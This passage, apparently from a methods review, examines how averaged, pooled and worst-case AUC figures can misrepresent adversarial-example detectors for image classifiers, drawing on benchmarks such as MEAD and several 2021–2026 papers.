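An evaluator can instead pool the adversarial examples from every attack and compute a single AUC. If the clean images and the detector are the same throughout, this pooled AUC is also a weighted average of the per-attack AUCs.

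Suppose there are n clean images and attack k has m_k successful adversarial examples. Pairing each example with each clean image gives n · m_k pairs, and the detector ranks AUC_k · n · m_k of them correctly, counting ties as half. Adding up the correct pairs for all the attacks and dividing by the total number of pairs gives

pooled AUC = (m₁ · AUC₁ + m₂ · AUC₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

The number of clean images cancels out, so each attack's weight is its share of the adversarial examples.

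Those shares depend on how often each attack succeeds, because evaluators usually discard failed attempts. An evaluator who tries every attack on the same 1,000 images may not realize that attacks with higher success rates count more. The next table shows the effect for a detector with an AUC of 0.98 on attack A and 0.03 on attack B.

| Successful examples from A | Successful examples from B | Pooled AUC |
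|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.894 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.116 |

For each attack, the detector's AUC is the same in all three rows. The detector looks good in the second row because attack B rarely works. That may be a fair reason to worry less about B, but readers can't tell from 0.894 alone that B rarely works.

The detector in the first row has nearly the same pooled AUC as one that can't distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones, but the two need different fixes. The detector that can't distinguish them would have an AUC of about 0.5 on both attacks and would catch about 5% of them at 5% FPR. If the first-row detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads, it catches about 90% of A and almost none of B at the same FPR, or 45% overall.

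The rule doesn't apply to Ma and colleagues' five AUCs. They matched the noisy images in each test to the attack, so the attacks do not share one set of unattacked images. Computing the pooled AUC would require the detector's score for each image.

### Pooling across datasets

Pooling also gives a misleading AUC when the datasets have different score ranges. Suppose a detector scores the clean images in dataset A at 1 and 2 and the adversarial examples at 3 and 4. In dataset B, it scores the clean images at 11 and 12 and the adversarial examples at 13 and 14. The AUC is 1 on each dataset but 0.75 when the scores are pooled, because the clean images in B score higher than the adversarial examples in A.

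Pooling all eight scores gives 16 pairs of one adversarial example and one clean image. The adversarial examples that score 3 and 4 each rank above only two of the four clean images, while those that score 13 and 14 rank above all four. Twelve pairs are therefore correct, and the pooled AUC is 0.75. All four errors come from comparing an adversarial example in A with a clean image in B, a pair that neither separate AUC includes.

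Pooling scores across datasets can also make a useless detector look useful. Suppose datasets A and B each have 100 clean images, and every score in B is higher than every score in A. Within each dataset, the scores are unrelated to whether an image is adversarial, so both AUCs are about 0.5. If the attack succeeds on 10 images in A and 100 in B, the pooled AUC is 0.70, because the scores differ between the datasets and most of the adversarial examples come from B.

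Separate AUCs are right for an operator who sets a separate threshold for each dataset. But an operator who applies a single threshold to a mixed stream would face the cross-dataset errors, so the pooled AUC would be relevant if the test had the same mix as the stream.

The same problem arises when the detector changes between cells. In the standard tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, each of the 45 cells has its own trained detector, so a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in two different cells. The average of the 45 AUCs then describes performance when the operator knows which attack is coming and picks the matching detector.

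### Good averages with almost no detection

A comparison in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a respectable average can hide. The paper tests its own detector, Argos, and two older ones on three datasets. Argos uses an image generator to redraw parts of the picture to fit the label the classifier assigned. If the label is wrong, the redrawn parts tend to clash with the rest.

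PixelDefend, an older detector, measures how probable an image's pixels are under a model of ordinary images. I-Defender measures how typical the classifier's internal representation of the image is for the predicted class. Argos uses both scores and adds two that compare the image with its redrawn versions.

The tests included a detector-aware attack, which Kiani and colleagues call "white-box". The table gives their overall averages and some further summaries of the same AUCs. The last column is for R-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 16 classes.

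| Detector | Mean AUC, all 32 cells | Mean AUC, 3 detector-aware cells | Lowest AUC | Cells below 0.5 | Detector-aware attacks caught at 5% FPR, R-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-Defender | 0.765 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 2 | 1% |
| PixelDefend | 0.886 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1 | 3% |
| Argos | 0.934 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0 | 45% |

PixelDefend has a high average AUC of 0.886, but it caught 3% of the detector-aware attacks on R-ImageNet, fewer than random flagging would catch. The detector-aware attack fills only 3 of the 32 cells, so it has a weight of 9% in the average. FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack, each at up to three budgets, fill 23 cells and have a weight of 72%.

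Kiani and colleagues also count what they call severe failures, the cells where a detector catches fewer than half of the attacks at 5% FPR. I-Defender has 23 of these, PixelDefend 12 and Argos 4. For PixelDefend, this count is more informative than the average.

Argos's advantage on the detector-aware attack is probably overstated. The attack tried to raise the two likelihoods that PixelDefend and I-Defender use as their scores. It did not try to influence the two measurements that only Argos has, because the attacker had no direct access to the redrawn images. A fairer test would target each detector's complete score. The case against relying on averages still holds, because the two older detectors did fail.

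### Choosing a detector's settings by its average

Averaging can also influence a detector's design before anyone reports a result. Ma and colleagues, for example, tuned their kernel-density and LID detectors by average AUC. Tuning this way can select a setting that does very well on four attacks but fails on the fifth.

Kiani and colleagues' tests of partial versions of Argos provide a clear example. The two versions below both use the distance between the classifier's internal representations of the original and redrawn images, but one adds PixelDefend's score and the other adds I-Defender's. The AUCs are for CIFAR-10.

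| Added score | DeepFool | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Detector-aware | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend's | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| I-Defender's | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Someone choosing by the mean AUC would pick the first version, which scores less than one point higher but can barely detect DeepFool. Choosing by the minimum would avoid this, but the AUC on PGD would be 21 points lower. Kiani and colleagues avoided the choice by using all four measurements, which gave AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

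### How papers from 2026 summarise their results

Krakover and colleagues report the AUC of their CLIP detector for seven attacks on each of four classifiers, along with an average for each classifier. The individual results show variation that the averages leave out. On Wide-ResNet, for example, the average is 0.925, but the lowest AUC for a single attack is 0.776.

Five of the seven attacks make noise-like changes, and the other two, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, make the smallest changes. An equal average over attacks therefore gives the noise-like group 71% of the weight. If each group counted for half, the average AUC would fall from 0.925 to 0.881 on Wide-ResNet and from 0.850 to 0.784 on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

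Averaging over similar attacks can mislead in other tasks too. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, describe an earlier detector for image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The detector, trained on FGSM examples, did well on related attacks but poorly on attacks with a different structure. Testing it on more attacks related to FGSM would have raised its average.

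Krakover and colleagues also average over different sets of attacks for different detectors. They compare their CLIP detector with two versions of a Mahalanobis-distance detector, one tuned separately for each attack and one general. To save computing time, they did not run either version on AutoAttack for two of the classifiers. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the published averages therefore cover seven attacks for the CLIP detector but six for the Mahalanobis detectors.

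| Detector, on ConvNeXt-Tiny | Published average | Average over the six shared attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, tuned for each attack | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| CLIP | 0.850 | 0.828 |
| Mahalanobis, general version | 0.834 | 0.834 |

The CLIP detector ranks second in the published column but third in the other, which excludes AutoAttack, one of its best results. The general Mahalanobis version's 0.6-point lead there is too small to show that it is better, but the CLIP detector's published lead over it comes from AutoAttack, which only the CLIP detector was tested on.

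The general version also shows why averaging over classifiers is risky. Its AUC on PGD was 0.983 with ConvNeXt-Tiny but 0.131 with ResNet34. Six of its seven AUCs with ResNet34 were below 0.5.

Krakover and colleagues also used the average over attacks to decide how to combine the ten caption similarities into one score. The method they chose has the highest minimum AUC as well, so choosing by the minimum would have given the same result. However, the seven AUCs they give for this method on a validation set are identical to their main results for DeiT-Small, which suggests that they used the same images to choose the method and to report its performance.

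Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the 45 AUCs from their standard tests without averaging them, which is the better practice. The mean would be 0.984 for their trained detector and 0.860 for classifier confidence, but confidence has the higher AUC in 6 of the 45 cells, all on Tiny ImageNet. The trained detector's lowest AUC is 0.910, in a cell where confidence reaches 0.970.

In a separate comparison that includes detector-aware optimisation, they do rank five detectors by their mean AUC over three attacks. Their own detector comes first on every attack, so its position doesn't depend on how the attacks are weighted, but the order of the other four on CIFAR-10 does. Kernel density has a lower mean than nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance (0.689 compared with 0.692 and 0.693) but a higher minimum (0.651 compared with 0.632 and 0.640). With 1,000 images of each kind, the standard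 error of one AUC would be about 0.012, so neither ranking of these three is reliable.

Sometimes the average is a fair summary. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a detector for camera-based systems, reports a mean AUC of 0.918 over five types of attack. The highest AUC is 0.961, on FGSM, and all five are above 0.88, so the mean is less than 0.04 above the minimum. Reporting the minimum alongside the mean would have made this clear.

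### Reporting many cells

1. **Publish the full table.** Each cell needs its AUC, the attack's success rate, and the numbers of clean images and adversarial examples. Seen and unseen attacks should be in separate columns, as should detector-unaware and detector-aware ones.
2. **Compare detectors cell by cell.** If one detector leads in every cell, no average is needed to rank it first. If the lead changes, say which attacks favour which detector. Use only the cells that all the detectors share.
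3. **Report the lowest AUC**, with the attack and strength that produced it. The lowest of many results is partly bad luck. If 45 independent cells all had a true AUC of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.01, the lowest measured value would typically be about 0.78. Repeating the worst cell with fresh images gives a fairer estimate.
4. **Report the share of cells below chance**, as a count and with the cells named. A percentage alone falls whenever someone adds easy cells. Results within two standard errors of chance should be listed separately, because their direction is uncertain.
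5. **State the weights of any average** and the reason for them. One reasonable choice is to give each family of attacks the same weight and divide it equally among the attacks and strengths in that family. For a pooled AUC, give the number of examples from each attack, and do not pool different datasets or separately trained detectors.

In research on making classifiers themselves robust, *MultiRobustBench* (2023) plots both an average and a worst-case score for 16 defences, and describes robustness to the worst-case attack as a significant open problem.

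For Krakover and colleagues' detector on ConvNeXt-Tiny, the summary under the full table could read: "The lowest of the seven AUCs is 0.628, on Carlini-Wagner, so none is below 0.5. The mean is 0.850 when each attack has equal weight, and 0.784 when the noise-like and smallest-change groups have equal weight." Even the minimum assumes that the attacker uses one method for every image. A stronger attacker could try all seven on each image and keep the result that the detector scores as least likely to be adversarial.

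## Counting an image as detected only if every attack on it is caught

An attacker who tries several attacks on the same image needs only one of them to get past the detector. MEAD, a 2022 benchmark by Granese and colleagues, therefore counts an image as detected only if the detector flags every successful attack on it. This worst-case scoring can give much lower AUCs than ordinary scoring, but part of the drop comes from the scoring method itself, because a detector with uninformative scores may no longer get an AUC of 0.5.

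### The rule, step by step

1. Choose a norm and a budget. All the attacks that share them form a group.
2. Apply every attack in the group to each test image.
3. Discard the altered images that the classifier still labels correctly.
4. Choose a threshold and run the detector on the altered images that remain. If it flags every remaining version of a photograph, that photograph is a true positive. If it misses even one version, the photograph is a false negative.
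5. Run the detector on the clean images. Each one it flags is a false positive.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every threshold and compute the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose a group has four attacks. One fails on the panda photograph, and the other three produce adversarial versions that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches the first two versions but misses the third, so the panda counts as missed. It counts as detected only when the threshold is below 0.3. Only the lowest score matters, so the worst-case AUC is the probability that the lowest adversarial score from a random photograph is higher than the score of a random clean image.

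The formula in the 2022 paper differs slightly from these steps. Read literally, it says a photograph can be a true positive only if every attack on it succeeds, which would rule out the panda. But Granese and colleagues count such photographs both when they describe the rule in words and when they discuss a photograph on which one attack fails.

### What the benchmark contains

FGSM, BIM and PGD each run with four objectives. In the table, p and q are the classifier's probabilities on the clean and altered images, respectively. The last three columns give each objective's value in an invented two-class example. The classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, and the attack lowers it to 0.5, 0.2 or 0.01.

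| Objective | Formula | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln q(true class) | 0.69 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ p ln(p/q) | 0.37 | 1.15 | 3.82 |
| Fisher-Rao distance | 2 arccos(Σ √(pq)) | 0.93 | 1.57 | 2.30 |
| Gini impurity | 1 − √(Σ q²) | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The attacker tries to maximize each of the four objectives. Gini impurity peaks at the decision boundary, while the other three keep rising beyond it. KL divergence and Fisher-Rao distance measure how far the classifier's output has moved from its output on the clean image, so neither uses the true label.

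The next table lists the attacks on CIFAR-10. An attack with four objectives counts as four attacks.

| Norm | Attacks | Budgets | Attacks per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | PGD | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 | 4 |
| L2 | PGD | 0.125, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 4 |
| L2 | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, each in its own group | none, 0.01, 0.1 | 1 |
| L-infinity | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.25, 0.5 | 12 |
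| L-infinity | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Square Attack | 0.125 | 13 |
| L-infinity | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 0.3125 | 13 |
| None | Spatial transformation | limits on rotation and shift | 1 |

That makes 24 groups and 134 attacks. On MNIST, Square Attack moves to the group at 0.3125, which then has 14 attacks.

The classifier is a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Granese and colleagues test five detectors on both datasets: natural scene statistics, kernel density with dropout uncertainty, LID, feature squeezing and MagNet. The first three are supervised. They are trained only on PGD examples with an L-infinity budget of 0.03125, then tested on every group.

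That budget is very small for MNIST. In the MNIST test, attacks at 0.03125 succeeded only about 1% of the time, so the supervised detectors probably learned from either very few successful attacks or mostly failed ones.

### The totals are averages

Granese and colleagues summarise each detector with one AUC per dataset. The last column below shows the CIFAR-10 AUC recalculated with equal weight for each of the 24 groups.

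| Detector | MNIST, published | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, equal weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | 0.907 | 0.718 | 0.667 |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.513 |
| LID | 0.854 | 0.640 | 0.584 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| MagNet | 0.934 | 0.646 | 0.585 |

Granese and colleagues calculate the published totals by averaging the groups within each norm, then averaging the four results for L1, L2, L-infinity and no norm. The spatial attack is the only one without a norm, so it makes up a quarter of the total, even though it fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on just 24% of images. Each L2 group has a weight of 2.5%.

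Which detector ranks first on CIFAR-10 depends on these weights. Natural scene statistics ranks first in the published column, partly because its AUC on the spatial attack is 0.885. Feature squeezing ranks first if each group gets equal weight.

### What an uninformative score would get

Granese and colleagues compare some results with "a random detector" but don't state what a random detector would score under their rule. The following derivation is not from their paper.

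Suppose K attacks all succeed on a photograph, and the detector's scores are random numbers unrelated to the images. Compare the K adversarial scores with the score of one clean image. The pair counts as correctly ranked only if the clean score is the lowest of all K + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so

chance level = 1 / (K + 1)

With one attack this is the usual 0.5. With four attacks it is 0.2, and with 12 it is 0.077.

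The ROC curve gives the same answer. A detector that flags a random 5% of images catches all four versions of a photograph with probability 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. In general, its TPR is FPR⁴, and the area under that curve is 1/5. The FPR at 95% TPR rises from 95% for one attack to 98.7% for four.

Real scores are rarely independent, because all the altered versions come from one photograph. If the four versions have identical scores, taking the lowest changes nothing, and the chance-level AUC returns to 0.5. The table gives approximate chance levels for cases between independent and identical scores, with four successful attacks and assuming normally distributed scores.

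| Correlation between versions of one photograph | Chance level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The chance level therefore depends on the detector as well as on the number of attacks, so two detectors tested on the same group of attacks can have different chance levels.

A useful detector can also have a worst-case AUC near 0.5. Suppose its ordinary AUC is 0.76 on each of four attacks, and its scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The worst-case AUC is 0.49 if an image's scores under the four attacks are independent, but stays at 0.76 if they are identical.

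### Is kernel density with uncertainty worse than random?

Granese and colleagues write that on CIFAR-10, kernel density with uncertainty is worse than a random detector in most settings. Its worst-case AUC is below 0.5 in 14 of the 24 groups, so they seem to have used 0.5 as the chance level. The table compares its results with MagNet's for one of those 14 groups, PGD with an L1 budget of 10.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL | Gini | Fisher-Rao | Worst case |
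|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 0.551 | 0.540 | 0.724 | 0.546 | 0.369 |
| MagNet | 0.479 | 0.476 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.478 |

Kernel density with uncertainty has an AUC above 0.5 for every objective and MagNet for none, yet MagNet has the higher worst-case AUC. This is probably because MagNet gives the attacked versions of an image such similar scores that taking the lowest score makes little difference.

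For independent scores, the chance level would be 0.2 if all four attacks succeeded on every image. But the attacks succeed on 81%, 53%, 47% and 43% of images, an average of 2.24 successful attacks per image. The chance level is therefore between 0.27 and 0.38, depending on how much the successes overlap. The measured 0.369 falls inside that range, and any positive correlation between the scores would raise the range.

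So we can't tell from 0.369 alone whether this detector is better or worse than random. The single-objective AUCs are more informative, and they are all above 0.5. They are also all above 0.5 in every L1 and L2 group where the detector's worst-case AUC is below 0.5 (eight groups on CIFAR-10 and 14 on MNIST), so there is no sign of a reversed score in those 22 groups.

The evidence is less clear for the other six low results on CIFAR-10, which are for L-infinity groups. Each "single-objective" AUC in these groups is already a worst case over at least three attacks, so a value such as 0.465 doesn't establish a reversal either.

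### A shuffled-score baseline

An evaluator who has the scores can measure the chance level directly:

1. For each photograph, collect the clean score and the scores of its successful adversarial versions.
2. Pick one of these scores at random and treat it as the clean one. Treat the rest as adversarial.
3. Compute the worst-case AUC over all photographs.
4. Repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The mean is the baseline, and the middle 95% of the results is the range to expect if the attacks have no effect on the scores.

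A photograph on which every attack failed keeps its clean score throughout. The shuffle preserves the number of surviving versions of each photograph and most of the similarity between their scores. Shuffling scores between photographs would destroy that similarity and lower the baseline towards 1/(K + 1), making many detectors look better than chance.

Publishing this baseline beside each worst-case AUC would take one extra column and make groups with different numbers of attacks easier to compare.

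### How far each detector falls

The gap between a detector's lowest single-objective AUC and its worst-case AUC depends on whether different attacks evade it on different photographs. On CIFAR-10, the largest gap in any group is 2.2 points for MagNet, 5.4 for natural scene statistics, 6.5 for feature squeezing, 24.9 for kernel density with uncertainty, and 28.9 for LID. A small gap means that if the hardest objective doesn't evade the detector on a photograph, the others probably won't either, which is how Granese and colleagues interpret MagNet's results.

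The gap between LID's single-objective and worst-case AUCs may be overstated. At an L1 budget of 40, its AUC is at least 0.838 on every objective, but its worst-case AUC is 0.549. A photograph can rank below a clean image in the worst case only if at least one of its surviving versions does, so the worst-case errors can't outnumber the total errors across the four objectives. Given the published success rates, LID's worst-case AUC should therefore be at least 0.61. Feature squeezing's worst-case AUC is also below its minimum at this budget, by about two points. One possible reason is that the single-objective and worst-case results used different sets of clean images.

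### A dip caused by one attack

For natural scene statistics with L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10, the AUC rises to 0.960, falls to 0.094, rises to 0.973 and then falls again. The make-up of the groups explains these swings, as it explained MagNet's dip in the section on attack strength.

A follow-up paper, *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023), tested the same type of detector on each attack separately. The table shows the worst-case AUC for each group of attacks and the lowest AUC on any one attack in that group.

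| Budget | Worst-case AUC | Hardest single attack | AUC on that attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 0.830 | BIM, Gini | 0.882 |
| 0.0625 | 0.960 | BIM, Gini | 0.973 |
| 0.125 | 0.094 | Square Attack | 0.094 |
| 0.25 | 0.973 | FGSM, Gini | 0.977 |
| 0.3125 | 0.632 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.646 |
| 0.5 | 0.825 | FGSM, Gini | 0.848 |

At a budget of 0.125, the detector's AUC is between 0.993 and 0.997 on every version of PGD, FGSM and BIM. Square Attack alone causes the collapse, and it appears in no other CIFAR-10 group. The original paper's four single-objective columns don't show this, because they all include Square Attack and list 0.094.

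The result for Square Attack alone is an ordinary AUC, so its chance level is 0.5. The detector scores far below that, ranking about 91% of pairs of clean and attacked images in the wrong order. Perhaps Square Attack's random changes shift the image statistics in the opposite direction from the PGD examples in the detector's training set.

Using the 1/(K + 1) formula as the baseline would hide this reversal. For 13 independent scores, the formula gives a chance level of 0.071, so a worst-case AUC of 0.094 would look slightly better than chance. To find a reversed score, an evaluator needs the AUC for each attack as well as the worst-case AUC.

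Group size also complicates comparisons between norms. Granese and colleagues say that L-infinity attacks are harder to detect than the rest, and note that these groups contain more attacks. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity average is the lowest of the three only for kernel density with uncertainty and for feature squeezing. For natural scene statistics and MagNet it is the highest, even though an L-infinity group has at least three times as many attacks as an L1 group.

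### Why adding attacks can raise the AUC

For feature squeezing, the worst-case AUC is often higher than the AUC on at least one single objective, although one would expect it to be no higher than any of them. At an L1 budget of 40, the worst-case AUC is 0.746, while the AUC on Gini attacks alone is 0.714.

The two results cover different sets of images. The Gini attack fooled the classifier on 70% of images and the cross-entropy attack on 95%, so at least a quarter of the images enter the worst-case test only through objectives other than Gini. Feature squeezing detects attacks using those objectives almost perfectly, with AUCs of about 0.99, so the extra images raise the average. Granese and colleagues explain the result the same way, noting that an image on which one objective fails is left out of that objective's test but can still count as a true positive in the worst-case test.

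This means that an attacker with more options can appear weaker. There are two ways to avoid the problem:

- Compute every AUC on the photographs that all the objectives fooled. The lowest score can't be higher than any single score, so on these images the worst-case AUC can't exceed a single-objective one.
- Fix the threshold at a stated false-positive rate and report the share of all test photographs with at least one version that fools the classifier and escapes the detector. Adding an attack can only raise this share or leave it unchanged.

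### Combining detectors to survive the rule

If detectors miss different attacks, combining them might catch more. The 2023 paper tests this with the four small networks from the section on detector-aware attacks, one for each objective. Each network outputs the probability that an image is adversarial, and each does poorly alone on attacks unlike its training examples. For example, the Gini network caught none of the PGD examples made with the Fisher-Rao objective at an L1 budget of 40.

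Granese and colleagues treat the combination as a game in which the attacker picks the worst attack and the defender doesn't know which one. They look for a single probability that minimizes the largest KL divergence between it and any of the four outputs. The solution is a weighted average of the four outputs. The method recalculates the weights for every image, so it needs no training data and can include any detector that outputs a probability.

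Because the only possible verdicts are adversarial and clean, only the highest and lowest outputs affect the result. The outputs in this example are invented.

| Outputs of the four networks | Ordinary average | Minimax combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An ordinary average ranks the second image as more suspicious. The minimax combination gives more weight to one network's confident detection, which suits worst-case scoring because only one network may detect some attacks. However, one confident false alarm also raises the score of a clean image.

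The next table compares the combination with natural scene statistics, the strongest supervised detector in the 2022 benchmark, under worst-case scoring.

| Group | CIFAR-10, scene statistics | CIFAR-10, combination | SVHN, scene statistics | SVHN, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, budget 10 | 0.540 | 0.568 | 0.369 | 0.730 |
| L1, budget 40 | 0.761 | 0.921 | 0.431 | 0.920 |
| L2, Carlini-Wagner | 0.564 | 0.534 | 0.410 | 0.542 |
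| L-infinity, budget 0.03125 | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| L-infinity, budget 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.889 | 0.329 | 0.892 |
| L-infinity, budget 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.946 | 0.467 | 0.929 |
| Spatial transformation | 0.885 | 0.827 | 0.912 | 0.902 |

On CIFAR-10, the combination has a higher AUC than the older detector in 19 of the 24 groups. The largest gain, 79.5 points, is in the group with Square Attack, so it comes mostly from the older detector's reversed score. The mean gain is 13 points over all groups, or 10 without that group. The combination still does little better than chance on the Carlini-Wagner attack, where chance is 0.5 because the attack is alone in its group.

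Part of the gain may come from the training data. Together, the four networks were trained on all four objectives at a budget of 0.125, while the natural scene statistics detector was trained at 0.03125. To isolate the effect of the combining rule, an evaluator could compare it with a plain average of the same four outputs and with one network trained on all four objectives.

Granese and colleagues also added natural scene statistics as a fifth detector and tested this version on the five CIFAR-10 groups where the original combination had done worse. The AUC rose in all five. At the smallest L-infinity budget, it rose from 0.823 to 0.899, higher than either method alone. But none of the five groups includes Square Attack. A detector with a reversed score might do harm there, since a single extreme output can change the result.

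The 2024 paper by Granese and colleagues keeps the same principle and computes the weights with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from information theory. It also adds a limit on the error for an attack that none of the detectors trained on:

error on the new attack ≤ error on known attacks + d + label disagreement

Here d measures how much the new attack's examples differ from the known ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. The last term covers inputs whose correct label differs between the two settings. If the error on known attacks is 5%, d is 0.1 and the labels agree, the error on the new attack is at most 15%. But if the new attack's examples are so unlike the training examples that the two never overlap, d is 2 and the limit is useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

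### An attacker who does not know the detector

None of MEAD's attacks tries to lower the anomaly score, and Granese and colleagues leave attackers who know the detector to future work. The benchmark's attacker creates up to 14 versions of a photograph, and the scoring rule then uses the version that best evades the detector.

Such an attacker couldn't tell in advance which version that is. Submitting every version would work if the operator ignored failed attempts, but an operator who blocks an account after one alarm would stop many of these attackers. An attacker with only one attempt would have to guess, so the average over the attacks would describe the risk better than the worst case.

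In later tests (see the section on detector-aware attacks), attacks that took the combined detector into account could roughly halve its worst-case AUC. These results do not support the 2023 paper's suggestion that a set of ordinary attacks might be as harmful as one designed against the detector.
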